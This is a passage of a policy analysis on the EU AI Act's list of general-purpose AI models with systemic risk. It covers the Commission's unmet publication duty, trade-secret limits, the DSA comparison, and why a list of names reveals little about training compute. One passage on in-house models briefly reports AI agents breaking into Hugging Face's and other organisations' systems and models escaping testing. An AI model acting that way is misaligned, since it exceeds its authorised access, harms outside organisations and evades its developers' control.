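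An alternative to counting compute is to test the models. Another study for the Joint Research Centre, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes combining the results of many benchmarks into a simple measure of capability. This would track capability more directly than compute does, but it couldn't replace a trigger that applies before training begins. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" when it explains the 10^23 guide value for the ordinary tier, but keeps it as the most suitable approach for now.

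The argument that the compute threshold works as a filter is stronger for models above it, whose providers can contest the classification, than for very efficient models below it, which the Commission may never notice.

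## What the law says about the list and what has been published

Notifications to the AI Office are confidential, and the public's main chance of learning anything from them is the list that Article 52(6) requires. The provision, reproduced on the European Commission's page for Article 52, requires the Commission to ensure that "a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk is published" and to keep it up to date, without prejudice to the need to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets.

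### A duty without a date

"Shall" in an EU law creates an obligation, so the Commission can't choose not to publish the list on the grounds that it would do more harm than good. It does have a lot of freedom over timing. Article 52 gives providers two weeks to notify and makes them wait six months before they can ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but it sets no deadline for the list. EU institutions must act within a reasonable time even where a law names no date. Only a court could settle how long is reasonable, and EU law rarely lets an ordinary member of the public bring such a case. The chapter that contains Article 52 has applied since 2 August 2025, so the Commission has had this duty for sixteen months.

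The Commission has just as much freedom over the contents. The list has to identify the models, but Article 52(6) doesn't require it to include their training compute, the date they entered the strict tier, or the reason they are in it. A list of names alone would satisfy the wording, but it wouldn't prove that any particular model had passed 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

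It is also unclear when a model should be added to the list. A model enters the systemic-risk category when it passes the threshold, which may happen during training, and Article 52(6) does not specify whether the list should include models that nobody outside the company has seen.

The Commission can keep the list up to date without keeping a record of past entries. If it reassessed a model and decided that the model no longer posed systemic risk, it could delete the entry without recording that it had been there. By contrast, the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), the form on which providers describe their training data, has a field for links to earlier versions of the summary. Researchers who want to know which models were classified as having systemic risk in a given year may have to save their own copies of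 the list.

### What the confidentiality rules protect

The Act's general confidentiality rule, *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in that work. It protects trade secrets and other business information, as well as inspections and investigations, public and national security, court and administrative proceedings, and classified material. The reservation in Article 52(6) covers only the commercial interests. A provider that wanted its model kept off the list for security reasons would therefore have to rely on Article 78, and would have difficulty showing that publishing the name of a well-known product helps an attacker.

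Article 78 requires the authorities to delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it, so a notified compute figure could be deleted before anyone outside the AI Office sees it. The article also allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements, so a foreign regulator could see figures that European researchers can't.

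EU law defines a trade secret in a 2016 directive, to which Article 78 refers. Information qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't readily get it
- it has commercial value because it is secret
- its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret

A compute figure to two significant digits probably meets all of these conditions. Most leading developers have stopped publishing such figures, and a rival could use one to estimate the developer's budget and plans. The date of a notification may also meet them for a while, since it can show when a company started a large training run. If the Commission left both out of the published list, its legal position would be fairly strong.

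### Whether a name can be a trade secret

The name of a released model can't be secret, because the provider must publish a summary of the training content before placing the model on the market. The Commission's template for that summary asks for the identity of the provider and the model. The *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents the template as a "common minimal baseline" for public information. The template also has a section on the overall size of the training data, which bears on D, the amount of training data in the 6 × P × D formula.

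A provider could argue instead that a model's classification as having systemic risk is confidential, because publishing it would tell rivals that the model probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. That would be new information about a model near the threshold, but not about the best-known models, which outside estimates already put far above it. A court would be unlikely to accept this reading of the confidentiality reservation, because the list exists to publish that classification and would have nothing left to publish without it.

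The argument for secrecy is much stronger for unreleased models. A provider may have to notify the AI Office before pre-training starts, so the Office can know about a model months before its launch. The name, or even the existence, of an undisclosed project could easily be a trade secret. This justifies waiting until such a model is released to list it, but it doesn't justify having no list.

Deciding what counts as one model is harder. The European Commission counts all of a provider's versions from one large pre-training run as a single model, so an entry that grouped several products would disclose that they share a run. The Commission acknowledges in its FAQ that non-public technical details may be needed to tell whether a release is a new model. An accurate list might show how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol are related, which AIAL couldn't work out, and OpenAI could reasonably object.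 The Commission could avoid the dispute by listing product names without saying which products it counts as the same model.

The Commission already has a procedure for confidentiality disputes in a related area. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which covers proceedings that may end in a fine for a model provider, lets it require a company to justify each confidentiality claim and supply a redacted version of the document. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose information because of an overriding interest, after giving the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision that takes effect at least a week later. These rules don't apply to the list, but they suggest that the Commission could resolve a disagreement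 over an entry in weeks, so trade secrets are a poor explanation for sixteen months without an entry.

### Arguments for withholding and for publishing names

The best practical reason for discretion is that the AI Office depends on companies to notify it of their models. The confidentiality rules aim to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" among authorities, according to Recital 167 of the AI Act. The same concern applies to providers, some of whom were already slow to share information. If a notification quickly led to a public entry, a company with a borderline model would have another reason to notify as late as possible, which would give the AI Office less warning of new models.

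The label is also unflattering, because "systemic risk" beside a product's name reads like a finding that the product is dangerous. Usually it means only that the model's training used more than a set amount of computation. If a company contests the classification and wins, few people might notice the correction. The Commission could address this by listing the model only after ruling on the provider's challenge, or by marking the entry as contested. For a model that has been on sale for a year and whose provider accepts the classification, neither argument is very strong.

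However, some companies need the list to work out their own obligations. A company that modifies someone else's model without knowing the original's training compute has to use a fixed limit to tell whether it has become the provider of the modified model. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. A company that used 10^23 FLOP to modify a model would therefore be a provider only if the original doesn't have systemic risk, and without a list it has to guess which limit applies.

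Providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply documentation to businesses that build on those models, unless the model has systemic risk. A small firm also can't easily tell which rule applies to the free model it downloaded.

Publication would also help the AI Office find models it has missed, because employees and outside experts could notice gaps in the list and report them.

The case for naming released models looks much stronger than the case against, though companies may still say that any disclosure helps their rivals. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* answers a similar objection to training-content summaries. It argues that a properly completed summary would reveal no meaningful trade secrets, because the major providers all train on more or less the same public data. The objection seems weaker still for a list of names, which contains far less information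 than a summary. The case for secrecy applies mainly to models that haven't been released.

### What the Commission has published

As of early December 2026, the Commission's own pages contain no list of models with systemic risk. In October, its page for Article 52 linked to one other resource, the Guidelines. In April, its page for providers set out the documents that companies must submit, including the notifications, and mentioned no public list. The Commission's press release of 30 July 2026 on the start of enforcement would have been an obvious place to announce one. It describes the extra duties of providers in the strict tier, the scientific panel and the new complaint tools, but none of the nine links at the end leads to a list of models.

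The same press release announces a different list, which the Commission published that day. It names the more than 180 organisations that had signed a voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. They had chosen to sign, so they had no reason to object to being named.

Readers may come across claims that the Commission has already named models. For example, a law firm's web page of June 2026 refers to a "Decision 2026/SR-01" covering three models, but no such decision is known to appear on the Commission's pages or in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The number also doesn't appear to follow the Journal's usual format, such as (EU) 2026/1755. Without an official source, the decision isn't reliable enough to use as data.

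The AI Office almost certainly has a working list that it has not published. It could hardly have sent providers of models with systemic risk the extra questions that Mätzler describes without deciding who those providers were.

The Commission hasn't explained the delay, but other work seems to have come first. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described an internal document that gave priority to procedural rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission adopted in July, and low priority to the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk. Those criteria are separate from the list, though both concern which models belong in the strict tier. The Commission is also reviewing the 10^25 threshold, and may not want to publish a list that it would soon have to shorten. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament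 and an ally of the Commission's president, has criticized its pace, calling enforcement "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

The Commission has also not published a full list of the companies that received its formal requests for information, so journalists have had to piece one together. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among more than 30 recipients, though according to Cornelißen the Commission has not confirmed this for OpenAI or Anthropic. The Commission has reportedly refused to say which model versions are available in the EU. That is harder to defend, because anyone with a European account can find out much of the answer by logging in.

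A researcher who doesn't want to wait could request the information under a 2001 regulation that lets EU citizens and residents ask for documents the Commission holds. The Commission normally has fifteen working days to reply. It must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A request limited to the names of released models would force the Commission to say whether it considers them confidential.

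### How the EU lists large online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, also sets stricter rules for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its requirement that the Commission publish a list of these services is worded almost the same as the one in the AI Act. Unlike the AI Act, the DSA specifies that the list must appear in the Official Journal and has no reservation for trade secrets.

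The Commission moved quickly under the DSA, which entered into force in November 2022 and required platforms to publish their user numbers by 17 February 2023 (Lacourt, *DSA*, 2023). It designated the first 19 services on 25 April, 67 days after that deadline, and named all of them in a press release (European Commission, *Digital Services Act*, 2023).

By the end of August 2026 there were 28, according to Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026). The European Commission keeps a public table of these services that goes well beyond a list of names. The entry for the shopping site AliExpress gives:

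- the company behind the service and the country where it is based
- the type of service
- its average monthly users in the EU, 104.3 million
- the date of its designation, with the decision itself
- each later enforcement step, with its date

The enforcement steps include two requests for information, from November 2023 and January 2024. Under the DSA, the Commission thus routinely publishes the kind of fact it has declined to give about OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act, so it can evidently name the recipient of a request without ruining an investigation.

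On 31 August 2026, a week after the AI Office sent its first requests to model providers, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which puts it in the strict tier of the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million EU users for ChatGPT, compared with 57.2 million for Reddit and 46.6 million for Roblox (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). ChatGPT is at three and a half times the tier's user threshold, while Roblox is less than 4% above it. A list of names alone would hide that difference, just as a list of AI models without compute figures would hide differences in training compute.

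The two laws differ in ways that partly excuse the Commission. Platforms have to publish their user numbers, so the DSA table reveals nothing they could have kept secret, whereas the AI Act lets providers report their compute in confidence. The DSA's extra duties start four months after the Commission designates a service, but a model provider's duties start when its model passes the threshold, whether or not the Commission has told anyone. The Commission can therefore apply the AI Act's strict tier without a public list, which probably explains much of the difference in speed.

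The DSA table can't replace the missing list, because it covers services rather than models. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface whose analysis Uuk summarises, notes that the DSA doesn't regulate how companies build or train models. A researcher can learn from ChatGPT's designation how many Europeans use it but not which models it uses, and OpenAI can replace those models without any change to the designation.

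## Which models a complete list would omit, merge or delay

Even if every provider notified the Commission on time and the Commission published each entry promptly, the list would differ from the set of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Some of those models would be missing, some would appear years late, and many products would share a single entry. A few entries might be models below the threshold.

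For example, a hypothetical provider has completed four pre-training runs, each well above 10^25 FLOP, and has released products in the EU from three of them.

| Pre-training run | First placed on the EU market | Releases so far | Is a list entry due in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | June 2025 | 4 | No, not until August 2027 |
| B | December 2025 | 5 | Yes |
| C | June 2026 | 2 | Yes |
| D | Never | 0 | No |

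The list would have two entries for the company, although it announced 11 models and carried out four training runs.

### Many releases, one model

The AI Act doesn't define when a changed model becomes a new one, so the number of entries depends on the European Commission's rule that all of a provider's versions from one large pre-training run are a single model. The five releases from Run B therefore share one entry, even if they have different names, prices and abilities.

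According to the European Commission's FAQ, providers constantly make small changes to models already on sale, and sometimes they do a lot of further training and sell the result under a new name. The Commission couldn't find a good boundary between changes that matter and changes that don't, so for now it groups all versions from one run to give companies legal certainty. A company can change a version number without changing the base model, or change the base model and keep the number, and recognising a new model may take "non-public technical details about the training process". An outsider who knew only the product names therefore could not reliably sort the 11 releases into their three runs.

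For measuring compute, one entry per run is arguably better than one per release. Pre-training still uses a huge amount of compute, and a researcher who treated run B's five releases as separate models would count that compute five times.

The boundary is less clear in some cases. If the provider resumed run B a year later and trained it on twice as much new text as it had originally used, the Commission's wording suggests that this would still be the same model, so the compute could triple without a new entry. The Guidelines name merging as one of the techniques that blur the boundary, but they don't explain which entry a model would belong to if the provider made it by merging the weights of runs B and C.

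How a small model is listed would depend on how the provider made it. If the provider cut down run B's weights, the small model shares run B's entry. If the provider instead trained it from scratch on run B's outputs, that looks like a new pre-training run, so the model would need its own entry if its own total training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP and would otherwise be absent. A customer would probably see no difference between the two kinds of small model.

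### Models from before August 2025

Run A is missing because Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models from before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the July 2026 amendment of the Act, the amendment postponed rules for high-risk AI systems but did not roll back anything already in force.

The Guidelines apply the extra time to a model's entire life. If the provider trained the model from run A further and launched the result in October 2026 as its new flagship, the flagship would legally be a model from June 2025 under the rule on versions. The Commission acknowledges in its FAQ that the transitional period may still cover a release "happening now". A fully up-to-date list could therefore omit the company's newest product but include older ones from run B.

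The gap covers most of the early history of models this large, including any of the roughly 30 models in Epoch AI's April 2025 count that were on sale in the EU. The extra time is for providers, so the Commission could arguably list the well-known models sooner, but it would have to rely on its own estimates of their compute.

Some of these models may never appear on the list. If a provider withdraws an old model before August 2027, it probably never has to notify the Commission. A provider that does notify would have a good case for contesting the classification, because a model that led the field in 2023 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP will be unremarkable compared with the most advanced models of 2027.

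Successful challenges would therefore tend to remove the older and smaller models, which researchers need in order to see where the trend began. They could also make the list inconsistent, because a model notified in August 2025 might stay on it while an equally capable model notified in August 2027 might be left off.

### Models that never reach the EU market

The Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The amended text keeps this rule, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Under the Guidelines, a provider places a model on the market by offering it through a chatbot, mobile app or programming interface, or by uploading it to a public repository for download in the EU. The supply has to be commercial, but it can be free. A Chinese company that posts its model's weights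 on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models, has therefore probably placed the model on the EU market, while one that sells a larger model only to customers in China has not.

The Commission also treats a model as placed on the EU market if its developer supplies it to a company outside the EU that builds it into a product for Europeans. The developer is normally the provider, but if it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, the company that makes the product becomes the provider. The law firm Weil's guide *Are you a GPAI model provider* advises American developers who want to stay outside the Act to write this exclusion into their contracts.

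The maker of the product would then have to notify the Commission of a model it hadn't trained, possibly without knowing how much compute the training took. An entry could also appear under a company that has never done a large training run, so a researcher who sorted the list by provider would credit the compute to the wrong company, and perhaps to the wrong country.

### Models that stay inside the company

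A complete list would omit run D if the company never intended to place it on the market, because providers only have to notify the Commission of models they train for that purpose. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

According to the Guidelines, in-house use counts as placing a model on the market if the company uses the model in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. If the imaginary provider used the model from run D to screen job applicants in Paris, for example, the model would probably have to be on the list. In its FAQ, the Commission says that internal use counts "at least" in these cases, so other cases may count too.

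Pistillo, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out an argument for a wider reading in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. If the company built run D into a coding agent for engineers at an EU office, it might therefore have placed run D on the market without selling it to anyone. Pistillo argues that the research exemption would cover few such uses, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products.

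The main objection comes from the same recital, which excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to what it sells and do not affect people's rights. Weil therefore advises that the Act generally doesn't apply to internal use. The objection seems convincing for an ordinary office assistant, but it would be weaker if the coding agent wrote much of the software that the company sells. Pistillo himself calls the question open.

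Whether the Act covers models used only in-house became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, which says that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, and warns that companies can't assume in-house models are out of scope. The legal commentary on Huxiu takes nearly the opposite view, that the Act's definitions exclude a research model that its developer never meant to release. It says the Commission could still designate such a model, though the provider's duties before release would remain uncertain. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and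 it was still unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. In contrast, California's law on frontier AI explicitly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

The Commission's rule on versions narrows the gap somewhat, because it treats an internal model and a released product from the same pre-training run as one model, covered by the product's entry. Only a run without any released version would be missing entirely. OpenAI's phrase doesn't make clear whether the model in the Hugging Face incident shared a run with a released product.

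A company may also keep a model in-house for a long time before selling it. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. If the Commission lists models only once they are public, the list will lag behind the most advanced systems in use by at least a similar period.

### Entries below the threshold

The Commission can also designate models that used less than 10^25 FLOP, if their capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act contains the criteria. In their 2024 wording, they include:

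- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- the model's benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it

ESM3, a model for designing proteins, is one candidate. It learns from proteins' amino-acid sequences, three-dimensional shapes and biological functions, and can fill in whichever of these a user leaves blank. EvolutionaryScale developed it in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, and released a version of the smallest for anyone to download.

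Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that the strict tier should include ESM3. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call these judgements subjective, and some researchers doubt that such tools add much real-world risk. Qureshi and colleagues also argue that the Commission could designate ESM3 despite its modest compute, because Annex XIII names biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs the Commission should consider.

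A model must be general-purpose before it can have systemic risk, and the Guidelines normally require a general-purpose model to generate language, images or video, which ESM3 doesn't do. The Act's own description is broader, because Recital 98 associates generality with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, but that the Commission could change this by reading "general-purpose" more broadly or revising the Guidelines.

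They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold, as the training compute of the smallest version, but that figure almost certainly belongs to the largest. With the 771 billion training tokens they report, the 6 × P × D formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the smallest version. For the largest, which has 98 billion parameters, it gives 4.5 × 10^23, which would match their figure if the model went through the data a little more than twice. The smallest version is the downloadable one, which worries them most. Its compute is probably far below even the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a guide for general-purpose models, so designating it would take a bolder reading of the law than they suggest.

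If the Commission did designate the largest version, a researcher couldn't tell from a list of names alone that it used a tenth of the compute threshold that most other entries had exceeded. Marking the entry as designated wouldn't fully solve this, because the Commission can also designate models above the threshold whose providers failed to notify it.

There would probably be few such entries. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out that even the broader criteria of Annex XIII are tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and they worry that the Act may therefore overlook smaller systems on which critical infrastructure depends. This helps researchers, because most designated models would be near the frontier in ability, even if they reached it with unusually little compute.

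### Models that another company has modified

The rule that groups versions applies only to work by the original provider or on its behalf. Another company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission made the limit relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one.

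Suppose a company downloads a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and trains it further with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than a third of the original model's training compute, so the company must notify the Commission, and the modified model gets its own entry. The official figure for the modified model includes the compute used to train the original, so it is 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A researcher who added the two entries would get 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although the two companies together used only 4.2 × 10^25.

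The list would gain no new entry if the second company had used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, even though that is more than twice the estimate for all of DeepSeek-V3's training that counts only active parameters. It would also gain none if the original provider had done the larger modification itself. The number of entries therefore depends partly on who does the training, which can be unclear when a customer pays to fine-tune a model that the original provider hosts. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

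Secrecy about compute also affects the count. A company that modifies a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of that, about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If the original model's compute is secret, the company has to use the fixed limit, a third of 10^25 FLOP, and becomes a provider after a fiftieth as much training. This should be rare, because the companies that are most secretive about compute usually don't release their weights either. The Commission expects that few modifications currently pass the limit, though the number may grow.

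### Late and missing notifications

Some providers will not comply. Companies that were training or planning a model with systemic risk in August 2025, for release after the start of that month, were supposed to notify the Commission by 16 August, but they faced no penalty for missing that date during the year without enforcement. A late notification mostly means a late entry on the list, which does researchers little harm if the model's release date is public.

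Missing notifications are more damaging because they probably aren't random. The largest American developers can hardly leave out their leading products, which outside estimates put far above the threshold. Companies with borderline models can more easily fail to notify, and so can companies with no office or assets in Europe. A non-EU provider must appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model with systemic risk on the market, but a company that ignores the duty to notify may also ignore the duty to appoint a representative.

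AIAL found a training-content summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. This is the best available hint that Chinese models would be the most likely to be missing from the list. It doesn't prove that the other Chinese developers failed to notify the Commission, since a company might file a confidential form without publishing anything.

The Commission must discover an unnotified model before designating it, and critics already question its enforcement resources, according to Uuk. Penalties may also work poorly against distant companies. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, but it can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, and a fine is hard to collect from a company that earns nothing in Europe.

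Some companies may prefer to leave the EU market, and Huxiu reports predictions that many models will soon become unavailable there. A provider that blocked European users before launching its next model would lawfully keep that model off the list, but researchers using the list couldn't tell it from a model missing because its provider had broken the law. In either case, a comparison of American and Chinese training runs based on the list would probably understate China's share.

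## What a list entry reveals about scale and timing

If the Commission published only what Article 52(6) requires, each entry on its list would give a model's name but no compute figure or date. When a model is listed because its provider notified it, a researcher can conclude that its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or at least that the provider expected it to. Statisticians call this a censored observation because it gives a limit but not how far beyond it the true value lies. The limit would not apply to the few models, if any, that the Commission designated below 10^25 FLOP.

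### How wide a range one entry covers

The list gives no upper limit on a model's compute, but the largest training run so far does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nearly 10^27 FLOP, about a hundred times the threshold, to train GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, according to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). Another developer may have trained a larger model without publishing enough for an estimate, so the true range could be wider.

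A hundredfold range in training compute corresponds to about 2.9 years of growth at the recent rate for frontier language models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for these models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. If compute grows g-fold a year, it takes log(R) / log(g) years to grow R-fold, so hundredfold growth takes log(100) / log(5), or about 2.9 years.

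| Largest training run | Range one entry covers | Years of growth at 4× a year | At 5× | At 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4, 2025) | 50-fold | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 10^27 FLOP (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) | 100-fold | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

On these figures, a listed model could be as large as today's largest or only large enough to have led the field in late 2023. This range widens every year because the largest training runs keep growing while the threshold stays the same. After one more year of fivefold growth, it would be 500-fold.

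Researchers would especially like official data on whether growth in training compute has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and that GPT-6 Astra, released 19 months later, used a little more than twice that. Growth between the two models is about 1.6-fold a year, far below the long-run trend. This may be a real slowdown or an accident of comparing two uncertain estimates. A list naming both models wouldn't help settle the question, because their entries wouldn't show the difference in compute.

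Some values in the range are more likely than others, which helps a little in estimating a model's compute. In mid-2025 Epoch AI identified 33 models that it believed had passed 10^25 FLOP, and gave a compute figure for 25 of them. The figures run from 1.0 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^26, but the median is 2.5 × 10^25 and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26. A guess of 2.5 × 10^25 for each of the 25 would have been within a factor of 2.6 of Epoch AI's figure for all except those two.

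A model's presence on the list can support a decent guess at its training compute if the researcher already knows how compute is distributed among models from the same period. That knowledge has to come from outside estimates, and it goes out of date quickly. The same guess for the flagship models of late 2026 would probably be too low by a factor of ten or more.

### Why a count of entries doesn't give the growth rate

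The length of the list can make up for the missing figures, since more models should pass the threshold as training runs get bigger, but only until nearly every new model is above the threshold.

In a hypothetical industry that releases 20 models a year, the base-10 logarithm of each model's training compute (25 for 10^25 FLOP, 26 for 10^26) follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8. The mean starts at 25 and rises by 0.6 a year, so the compute of a typical model roughly quadruples annually.

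| Year | Mean of the logarithms | Typical model | Share above 10^25 FLOP | Expected new entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 50% | 10.0 |
| 2 | 25.6 | 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 77% | 15.5 |
| 3 | 26.2 | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 93% | 18.7 |
| 4 | 26.8 | 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 99% | 19.8 |

The number of new entries rises by 55% in the second year, 21% in the third and 6% in the fourth, although compute grows fourfold each year. From then on, the number of new entries follows the number of releases. The list would gain about 20 entries in year 5 whether training runs stopped growing or grew a hundredfold. In the real industry, the biggest developers' flagship models have probably reached this stage already.

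Even before that stage, the count mixes three things together:

n = N × Φ((m − 25) / s)

Here n is the number of new entries, N is the number of models released, m is the mean of the logarithms and s is their standard deviation. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The list gives n, but one equation can't determine the three unknowns N, m and s. With s fixed at 0.8, the 15 or 16 entries of year 2 could equally come from 20 releases with a typical size of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, 31 with a typical size of 10^25, or 98 with a typical size of 1.6 × 10^24. The typical model in the first case is 25 times as large as in the last.

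A researcher could try to estimate N by counting launches reported in the press, but this is hard because some launches are new versions of an old model, and the Commission would merge them. An accurate N would give the share of models above the threshold, and from that the ratio (m − 25) / s, which rises by 0.75 a year in the example. Turning this ratio into a growth rate still requires s. The same counts imply that compute grows 2.4-fold a year if s is 0.5, fourfold if s is 0.8, and 5.6-fold if s is 1.0. Measuring s requires compute figures for individual models, which a list of names does not include.

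Small errors also matter more as the share approaches 100%. If 19 of the 20 models appear on the list, the formula puts the typical model at about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If one provider is late and only 18 appear, the estimate falls by about half, to 1.1 × 10^26. If all 20 appear, the formula gives no estimate, because any sufficiently large mean fits.

Real training runs may not follow a bell curve. Kumar and Manning considered fitting a standard distribution to past data but decided against it, partly because they couldn't tell which one, if any, fitted well. A more realistic distribution would normally take more numbers to describe, and the list would still supply only one a year, so the count wouldn't be enough to estimate it.

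Kumar and Manning work in the opposite direction, from total compute to the number of models. They estimate how much compute the world will use for AI, how much of that will go into training, how big the largest run will be and how the rest will be divided among smaller runs. Their median forecast is that 77 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028. The number of models grows 1.7-fold in 2026, 1.5-fold in 2027 and 1.4-fold in 2028. They assume that compute for AI keeps growing about 4.1-fold a year, so someone who saw only the model counts might think that AI was slowing down.

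Epoch AI projects such counts from investment in the largest training run, the number of models released each year, and the number of models close to the largest in size. A change in the count could come from a change in any of these.

The count can even rise because the biggest runs are smaller. Suppose developers use 10^27 FLOP for training in a year. Splitting it into two runs of 5 × 10^26 adds two entries to the list, while splitting it into 20 runs of 5 × 10^25 adds 20, and the largest run is a tenth of the size. Both splits are plausible, because Kumar and Manning let the largest model's share of a year's training compute vary from 5% to 50%, based roughly on past data.

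The order in which models join the list does not reliably show which used more training compute. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train the older GPT-4.5, probably because competitive pressure left too little time for a larger run. OpenAI's total compute for GPT-5, including experiments, was still likely greater, since its projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The Commission's counting rules exclude most experiments, so even an exact official figure would have been smaller for GPT-5. Because OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the transitional rule for older models could put it on the list after GPT-5.

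### Five dates, of which outsiders normally see two

Researchers who plot compute against time need a date for each model, and a model on the list has at least five:

- the day its provider knows that training will pass 10^25 FLOP
- the day training actually passes it
- the day the provider notifies the Commission
- the day the provider places the model on the EU market
- the day the Commission adds the model to the list

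For a large model, these dates can be most of a year apart. The table below uses a hypothetical training run of 10^27 FLOP that starts on 1 March and runs at a steady speed for 180 days, ending on 28 August. In this example, the provider notifies the Commission on the last permitted day, tests the model for two months after training, and sells it from November, and the Commission updates its list every quarter.

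| Date | Event | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | The provider estimates the run's compute and knows it will pass the threshold | No |
| 1 March | The provider notifies the Commission | No |
| 2 March | The run passes 10^25 FLOP | No |
| 1 November | The provider places the model on the EU market | Usually |
| 1 January | The Commission adds the model to the list | Yes |

The end of the run isn't among the five dates, because nothing in the notification procedure depends on it.

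#### The day a run passes the threshold

If the Commission published the date each model passed 10^25 FLOP, researchers would know roughly when a large run started. The invented run passes the threshold after 1% of its compute, less than two days in. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. A cluster of that size passes the threshold within days. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate. If all of it trained one model at a third of its peak speed, the model would pass the threshold in under six hours.

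A smaller run passes the threshold later in its training. A model that uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, for example, passes it when training is 83% complete. A researcher who doesn't know a model's total training compute therefore can't tell whether its date falls near the beginning or the end of the run.

For the biggest models, the gap between that date and the end of training is growing. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have been getting longer, and expects them to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which longer runs probably won't make economic sense. If training compute grows fivefold a year, dating a nine-month run by its start instead of its end distorts the trend as much as getting its compute wrong by a factor of 3.3. Longer runs have also accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so Epoch AI warns that growth could slow once runs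 stop getting longer. Anyone looking for that slowdown would need both the start and end dates of each run to work out how long it lasted.

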